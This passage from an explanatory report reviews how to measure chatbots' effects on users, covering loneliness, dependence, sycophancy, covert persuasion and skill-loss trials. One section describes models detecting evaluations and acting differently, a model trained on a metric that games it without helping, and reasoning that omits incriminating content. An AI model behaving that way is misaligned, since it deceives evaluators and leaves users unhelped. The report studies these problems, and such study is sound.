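Such a trial has to be large. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. A difference of 0.1, which is small for one person but could matter across millions, would take 1,600 people per group. Nobody could afford a trial of this size for each of 809 metrics, so researchers would have to choose a few behaviours linked to the worst suspected harms. Comparing existing models would be cheaper, but they differ in so many ways that it would be hard to attribute any effect to one behaviour.

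ImpactBench's developers had not run this study when they released the benchmark, and they say the essential next step is to link its scores to real outcomes. OpenAI's 2025 accounts of its emotional-reliance test describe grading the model's responses but do not report any follow-up of users.

Researchers have at least studied how some of these behaviours affect people. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Science* on real, unresolved conflicts, in which sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is a good reason to test for sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a model with a worse sycophancy score on ImpactBench does more damage.

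### Models that recognise a test, and models trained to pass it

Even a proxy that predicts harm well could fail if models behave differently during testing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine to what extent the ten models detected that the user was simulated. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. It might also behave worse, if it infers that researchers are looking for bad behaviour and produces it.

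The typing mistakes were meant to make the simulated users more natural, but they didn't clearly change how many failures the test found. Reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it has detected a possible test helps only if the reasoning mentions one. OpenAI measures how often GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, but it also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to include incriminating information. Comparing a model's test results with samples of its real conversations is a better check. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT's traffic, but outsiders usually can't.

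Training a model on a test's criteria can also make its score less informative about harm to users. OpenAI uses its written guide to emotional reliance both to teach its models and to track their performance, so a high score shows that a model has learned the guide but is weak evidence that users are better off. The same problem could arise with ImpactBench, which publishes its scenarios and transcripts and suggests that companies could feed failures back into training.

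Suppose a developer trains the coding assistant to pass a metric that rewards asking what the trainee has tried. The assistant could learn to ask the question and then fix the program whatever the trainee answers. The judge would find the question in the transcript and pass the conversation, but the trainee would learn no more than before.

Developers can make this less likely by keeping part of the test out of training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. For emotional reliance, clinicians who had no part in the company's guide could write and grade the test conversations. A developer that trains heavily on a metric should also repeat the trial with real users, because the old β was measured on models that had not yet learned to pass the test.

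## How to measure effects on users over weeks and months

To find out whether a product changes people, evaluators have to follow real users over time. The three main methods are to assign people to use an AI system, assign existing users to stop using it (a deactivation experiment), and analyse logs of users' ordinary conversations.

| Design | Comparison group | What it can establish | Typical length |
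|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned use | People with no AI, another daily task, or another version of the model | Whether using AI, or one feature of it, changes people | Three or four weeks |
| Deactivation | Users who keep their access or give it up only briefly | What changes when established users stop | Two weeks, plus a follow-up |
| Log analysis | None, though analysts can compare topics or periods | How often a pattern occurs in real conversations | A week for a snapshot, a year for a trend |

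In an assigned-use trial or a deactivation experiment, researchers assign participants to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups start out about equally lonely, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the assignment. When researchers compare groups of users in logs, the groups may have differed from the start. If users who confide in a chatbot seem distressed, the chatbot may have distressed them, or they may have turned to it because they were already distressed.

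### Assigning people to use AI

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Four questionnaires measured loneliness (from 1 to 4), time with friends and family (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. The team measured loneliness and socialising separately because people can feel lonely in company or contented alone.

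By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because all nine groups used one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Comparisons between the conditions are more informative, and the differences were small. Voice users ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. People given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. These estimates are weaker evidence because they adjust for how long people talked, which the voices themselves increased. Participants also talked for only 5.3 minutes a day on average.

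*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the trial, reports that a month of assigned conversations shifted participants' preferences for support towards AI, even among people who had not chosen to discuss personal matters with it. A loneliness scale alone would not have detected this shift.

Later trials used better comparison groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some participants chatted daily with Replika, a companion app, while others played word games. A control task like this separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of doing a daily task for a study.

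In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. During that time, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers had chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

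*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most precise null result, from a British trial. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (inclined to joke, express feelings and take a personal interest in the user). They assigned 2,028 adults to talk with versions of different strengths on weekdays for four weeks. Emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, did not differ detectably between the more and less relationship-seeking versions. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average differences.

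Attachment did change, with users of the warm versions 6 points sadder on a scale of 0 to 100 when conversations ended, although the extra appeal of those versions faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who grew sadder at parting while liking the model less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm". It is 1 divided by the difference in risk, which here is about 4 percentage points. The pattern is not a diagnosis, but it is useful to measure because an average change of zero can hide changes in some users.

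Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who used the model only once. A month later, that conversation had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship in future. A month of conversations with a warm version did increase this desire, so a one-session test would have missed the effect.

Some trials have found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that conversations with companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a stranger did. In another study, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week trial, students given a wellness companion app improved in wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it. Evaluators should therefore choose scales and statistical tests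 that can detect improvement as well as harm.

### Paying users to stop

Trials that assign people to use AI reveal little about people who already use it routinely. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. Because both groups gave up AI for a time, participants had less reason to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

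About four in five of these people had used AI for social purposes at some point, but few used it mainly for that. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the team collected.

On average, loneliness fell further in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations of the starting scores (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The p-value means that if stopping had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

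An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. On Fang and colleagues' loneliness scale, scores averaged across the eight questions had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so an effect of this size is about 0.6 points in total across the eight answers. That is as if six people in ten had changed one answer by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely". If the scores follow a bell curve and you pick one person at random from each group, the one who gave up AI for two weeks will be less lonely about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

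The two-week group also met people in person more often (β = 0.18) and felt better supported. In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people than the one-day group did, and that gap widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, though the average difference over the whole period was not statistically significant. Mood, general wellbeing and working hours didn't change detectably, though working hours don't measure how much work people got done.

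In the two-week group, 7.7 percent of written responses described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. This is the reverse of what happened with the invented programmer, who stopped asking her colleagues questions once she had a coding assistant. It may help explain why loneliness fell, but 42 percent of responses described little or no change in social life.

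Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had grown. It's also unclear how far people had gone back to their old habits. The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

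The experiment has other limits. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so those who depend on it most may have stayed away. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, so the groups differed in pay as well as AI use. The team had also planned to compare just the first and last surveys, but later chose a model that used all of them. It reports that the simpler method gave similar estimates.

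### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A longer study suggests that small effects like these do not necessarily grow with time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

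Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

One likely reason is that users seldom encountered the persuasion during the eight weeks. The covert chatbot could attempt it only when the user raised economic policy, which many people seldom discuss with a chatbot. Evaluators should therefore record how often users encounter the behaviour under study as well as how long they have the product. A chatbot that flatters people in every conversation exposes them to its behaviour far more often over the same eight weeks.

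The comparison might change over time, because opinions can drift back after a persuasive conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the same share of the 21 points remained, that would leave 8 or 9 points, still much more than 1. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for covert political argument, but we can't infer from it whether loneliness or dependence builds up slowly.

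### Searching logs for rare patterns

Trials involve at most a few thousand people, whereas a developer's logs contain millions of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could disempower users in one of three ways:

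- Reality distortion: the model could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements over to the model.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four warning signs: vulnerability, attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority.

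Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

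Such rare events require very large samples. If a pattern occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a sample of *n* will contain about *k* = *n* × *p* cases, and chance alone gives the estimate a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 1.96 ÷ √*k*, as a fraction of the estimate. For *p* = 0.076 percent:

| Conversations examined | Expected cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 | ±71% |
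| 100,000 | 76 | ±22% |
| 1,500,000 | 1,140 | ±6% |

A reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47 percent chance of finding no cases. To estimate the rate to within 10 percent, an analyst needs about 384 cases, which would take about 500,000 conversations to find. Comparing subjects or months takes that many conversations for each one.

As with OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment, however, a large sample doesn't correct a classifier's bias. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. If moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones, a few such mistakes could inflate the severe rate substantially. The screening step pushes the estimates down, because it missed slightly more than a tenth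 of the moderate and severe cases in validation.

Most of the ratings concern potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the model wrote. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and say so.

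The number of people affected is also unknown, because the team could analyse only single conversations. If everyone had 100 conversations a year and severe reality distortion occurred at random, about 7 percent of users would experience it at least once. If the same few people experienced it every day, far fewer users would be affected, but each would be much worse off. Telling these cases apart requires linking each user's conversations over time, which makes privacy harder to protect.

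Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and without a comparison group the team couldn't determine the cause. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relied on ratings would have judged them successful.

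### How many people a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. With *d* = 0.1, the 16 ÷ *d*² rule calls for 1,600 people per group to give her an 80 percent chance. If a share *a* of participants will drop out, she has to recruit

*N* = 16 ÷ (*d*² × (1 − *a*))

people per group. With 20 percent dropout, that is 16 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 2,000 per group, or 4,000 in total.

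She can reduce this number by also measuring everyone's loneliness at the start. Lonely people tend to stay lonely, so the first scores predict much of the variation in the final scores, and removing that variation makes the effect of the treatment easier to detect. If the correlation between first and last scores is *r*, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, she needs 720 people per group instead of 2,000.

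Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3. They were able to detect a smaller one, 0.10, with only 625 people because they surveyed each person up to five times. Their p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045, and a study that precise would detect a true effect of 0.10 only about 60 percent of the time. When studies have modest power, the ones that reach significance tend to be those in which chance enlarged the effect, so the true effect may well be below 0.10. Repeating the study with two or three times as many people would be worth the cost.

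Even the trial with 4,000 people would miss a severe harm to 1 user in 1,000. After dropout, 1,600 people remain in the group using AI, and on average 1.6 of them would suffer the harm. There is a 20 percent chance that none would. Even if each victim's loneliness rose by 3 standard deviations, a very large increase, the group's average would rise by only 0.003 standard deviations. By the basic rule, detecting that rise would take about 1.8 million people per group.

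Counting victims is more efficient than averaging scores, but still expensive, because severe crises also happen to people who don't use AI. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has such a crisis during the study without AI, and 2 in 1,000 have one with it. The number of people who must finish in each group is about

7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500,

where 7.84 again comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. With 20 percent dropout, the evaluator would have to recruit about 29,400 people per group. She could instead search logs for possible cases and then follow up those users, with their consent, alongside similar users whose conversations raised no concern. That wouldn't be a randomised trial, but it would be far more likely to find the people who were harmed.

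### How long studies go wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that people drop out at random, but they often don't. In the deactivation experiment, 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group missed the final survey, perhaps because the one-day group had less money at stake. Suppose the people who left the one-day group ended up 0.3 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. Including them would lower that group's average loneliness by 0.26 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations, which would remove most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model assumes instead that leavers resemble stayers who gave similar earlier answers. Their results were similar when they reweighted the data to allow for the uneven dropout. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out differences that no survey recorded.

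Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those had given up chatbots. The study corrected for this loss by modeling who was likely to return, but with 63 percent of the sample missing, the results depend heavily on that model being right. An evaluator planning a year-long study would do better to spend part of the budget tracing a random sample of the participants who drop out.

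Participants also ignore their assignments. Only 81 percent of the two-week group who finished had avoided AI throughout. In a trial of assigned use, members of the group without AI may open a chatbot on their own phones. If the people who use AI anyway get its full effect, then

measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the treatment group − share using it in the control group).

If 95 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other use AI, a true effect of 0.10 will appear as 0.06. The evaluator would need nearly three times as many people to detect it, about 5,600 per group instead of 2,000. Excluding people who didn't follow their assignment biases the comparison, because those who can't stop using AI for two weeks may be the most dependent. Researchers usually analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and separately report the estimated effect on those who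 complied.

Nearly all the outcomes in these trials are self-reported. Participants in a deactivation experiment know they have given up AI, and some may expect to feel better for it. At Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, reported use conflicted with recorded use, which shows why a second source matters. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural measure by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end. The 44% who did had, on average, reported much more sadness at parting than the others. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest version, so politeness or curiosity may have played a part.

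Comparisons of heavy and light users are the easiest to misread. Fang and colleagues found that participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But the study assigned only the type of chatbot and a minimum of five minutes a day, so participants chose how much longer to talk. The analysis adjusted for starting loneliness, which predicted final loneliness far better than usage did. That adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that leaves someone lonelier and also leads them to talk to the chatbot more. Randomly assigning people to 5 or 30 minutes a day would show whether longer use causes these outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' experiment found no detectable relationship between how much people used the chatbot each day and how much they benefited from stopping, though people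 who had held an account for longer benefited more.

Using one fixed version of a model throughout a study ensures that every participant gets the same treatment, but most people will be using something else by the time the results appear. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Zhao and colleagues instead studied ChatGPT as it was in mid-2026, which made their results more current but harder to attribute to any one model.

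Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, using the same scale as for the versions in their trial. On that scale, 0 was their unaltered model and 1 was the warmest version. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, and attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5. A developer can score a new model within a day and get a rough forecast of its effect on attachment. The forecast holds only if warmth affects people in the same way whichever model it comes from, so researchers would have to repeat the trial on newer models from time to time.

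## How to measure skill loss

The trials of loneliness and attachment relied mostly on self-reports. These are a poor measure of skill, because someone who has just finished a task with a chatbot's help can easily mistake its ability for her own. An evaluator has to test what she can do without the chatbot.

### Atrophy, impaired formation and the withdrawal test

The same person can be at risk of both skill atrophy (losing a skill) and impaired skill formation (never acquiring it). Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a professional becomes a learner again when she takes up an unfamiliar code library. The distinction matters for measurement because atrophy lowers unaided scores, while impaired formation can occur even when those scores rise.

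A withdrawal test compares what people can do unaided after working with AI with what similar people can do who never had it. Suppose the company behind the coding assistant wants to know whether trainees who use it still learn to trace faults. An evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Baseline: she tests all the trainees without the assistant, then randomly assigns half of them to use it.
2. Assisted practice: both groups spend a month repairing the same faulty programs.
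3. Removal: she switches the assistant off.
4. Unaided test: both groups repair new programs that require the same reasoning.
5. Delayed retest: a month later, both groups take another version of the test.

She might get these invented scores out of 100:

| Stage | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 40 |
| Practice | 90 | 55 |
| Unaided test | 50 | 60 |
| Retest | 44 | 58 |

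If *K*₀ is the unaided score at baseline and *K*₁ the unaided score afterwards, the effect of the assistant is

(*K*₁ − *K*₀ with it) − (*K*₁ − *K*₀ without it) = (50 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −10.

The trainees with the assistant improved by 10 points, but they would have improved by 20 without it. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this shortfall and look like success. By the retest, the shortfall has grown to 14 points.

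The retest is meant to measure learning, which psychologists distinguish from performance during practice because learning lasts and carries over to new problems. Fan cites research on "desirable difficulties", which found that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder. An assistant that makes practice easier may therefore reduce how much people learn.

To test for atrophy, the evaluator would instead recruit programmers who can already trace faults, and the comparison group would keep tracing them by hand. She would also need a much longer practice period, since people are unlikely to forget a well-learned skill in a month.

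### When practice scores point the wrong way

Productivity studies usually stop at the second step, which measures how much people produce with the tool. The result can be misleading about skill.

The clearest demonstration is a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. One group of classes practised with their books and notes, a second had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer anything, and a third had a guided tutor that used the same model but gave hints and withheld the answer.

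The 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average marks for the first group and the adjusted differences for the other two. On a scale of 0 to 100, they work out as follows:

| Group | Practice | Change | Exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% |

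A school that looked only at practice marks would have preferred the unrestricted chatbot to textbooks, but students who used the chatbot did worse on the exam. The 17 percent loss is 5.4 marks, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 10. For the guided tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 3 marks to a gain of 2, so the trial rules out a large loss but gives no evidence that students learned more with the tutor than with textbooks.

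The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the result. It answered only 51 percent of the practice problems correctly, but its errors in reasoning, which sharply lowered practice marks, had no clear effect on marks for the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used the chatbot as a crutch. It's less clear why the tutor did better. Its instructions told it to give hints, but they also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and the trial didn't test these features separately.

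Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

The trial used the previous year's grades as its baseline but had no delayed retest, which is one of the five steps. The exam came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the following month.

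Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar split outside an experiment, in a much larger data set of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform, as Fan reports. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores rose when they were unsupervised and fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. FutureEd's *From the Field* cautions that this working paper doesn't settle how much harm AI is doing, and other things about students also changed in those years.

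### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Even brief help can lower unaided scores for a while. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials of about 15 minutes each. Half practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

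| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first trial overstates the damage. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but members of the AI group could reach that threshold by copying. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, which left a stronger control group. In the repeat trial, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost access to the AI, so both groups lost an aid. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the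 difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The 6-point gap is therefore the better estimate for fractions. The evidence on giving up is more mixed, since skipping clearly increased in the reading trial but not in the more careful fractions trial. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some participants may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing a convenient tool, and they might have persisted in a real exam. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

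### Learning at work

Adults learning on the job can also learn less when they use AI, even without a clear gain in speed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. In a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

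Anthropic, which ran the trial, also sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked, based on screen recordings:

| Style of use | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
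| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took slightly less than the 25 minutes that group needed. The table is a weak basis for advice because the top row describes only two people. The engineers also chose how to work, and those who ask good follow-up questions might have learned more anyway.

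Management consultants who used AI did much better on unfamiliar work than those who didn't, but learned no more from it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) analysed 487 BCG consultants who each completed two data science tasks. One group had GPT-4 and training in how to use it, while the other had training in ordinary web resources. The GPT-4 group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction.

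Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well. The GPT-4 group's gains disappeared without the tool, which is evidence that its members failed to learn rather than that they lost skills they already had. Five questions are too few to detect a modest difference in knowledge. According to an earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the GPT-4 group did become more confident in ChatGPT. For four problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did.

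The exception is a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. Tsipursky (2026) summarises the results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up communication habits from stronger ones.

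An outage works quite well as an unplanned withdrawal test because agents can't choose when it happens. It is also closer to ordinary work than a quiz on an unfamiliar library. But the evidence comes from one firm and one kind of work, and an outage shows what agents can do that day, not whether they would keep the skill for months after losing the assistant. The evidence is still hard to reconcile with the view that AI help always makes people less capable. Tsipursky suggests that an agent who edits a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback, while a student who copies a solution misses the practice. The studies did not test that explanation.

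### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The trials so far concern people learning something new. The best-known evidence that existing skills atrophy comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

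A decline of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group that never got AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' more specific objections. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

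Another explanation is that the doctors kept their skill but paid less attention. The AI was available on some days and not others (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The Polish team suggested that doctors had become less motivated and focused without it. Patients would be worse off either way, but a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill would need retraining.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to a proper withdrawal test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori was also a co-author of the Polish study. The measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

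| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds in the first phase, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end of that interval would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish drop, so the trial makes severe deskilling less likely but doesn't rule it out. The AI also hadn't noticeably helped these doctors, and people may be slow to depend on a tool that does little for them.

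For the inexperienced doctors, "no change" is harder to interpret. On average, their procedures in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. Their results did improve, but almost none of the improvement remained once the researchers adjusted for differences in patients. The trial included no trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether the AI held these doctors back or whether doctors at that stage improve slowly anyway. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

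### Why the results differ

Most recent experiments on AI in education have found positive effects. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. He had expected the opposite. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. He now thinks that AI can improve learning.

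To check whether researchers might be hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies whose plans he could confirm were registered in advance. Nine of them (64 percent) were positive, almost the same as the 65 percent in the whole collection. That is somewhat reassuring, but with only 14 studies the 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 87 percent. Fan cites a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education that did find substantial publication bias, and a review of 56 studies in which only 21 percent were large enough to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

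Counting studies also doesn't show how most students fare, because researchers often test carefully designed tools and lessons. Deming himself calls the status quo in classrooms the worst way to use AI. He describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam and 49 percent on a supervised final. This is a very crude withdrawal test, since the exams differed and many students dropped out in between, but few people would take the 96 percent as a measure of what the class knew.

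The design of the tool explains part of the variation, and the evidence for this factor is the strongest because researchers have randomised it. The Turkish students did worse after using a chatbot that gave answers, but not after using one that gave hints. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. Results from specialised tutors may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which tend to do the work for students who press them, as ImpactBench's learning scores suggested.

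But withholding answers has limits. In another trial in Fan's review, the odds that students revised their work were roughly three times as high with direct feedback as with only prompts to reflect. Novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that discouraged people from just asking for answers brought their unaided scores close to those of people without AI, but not above them.

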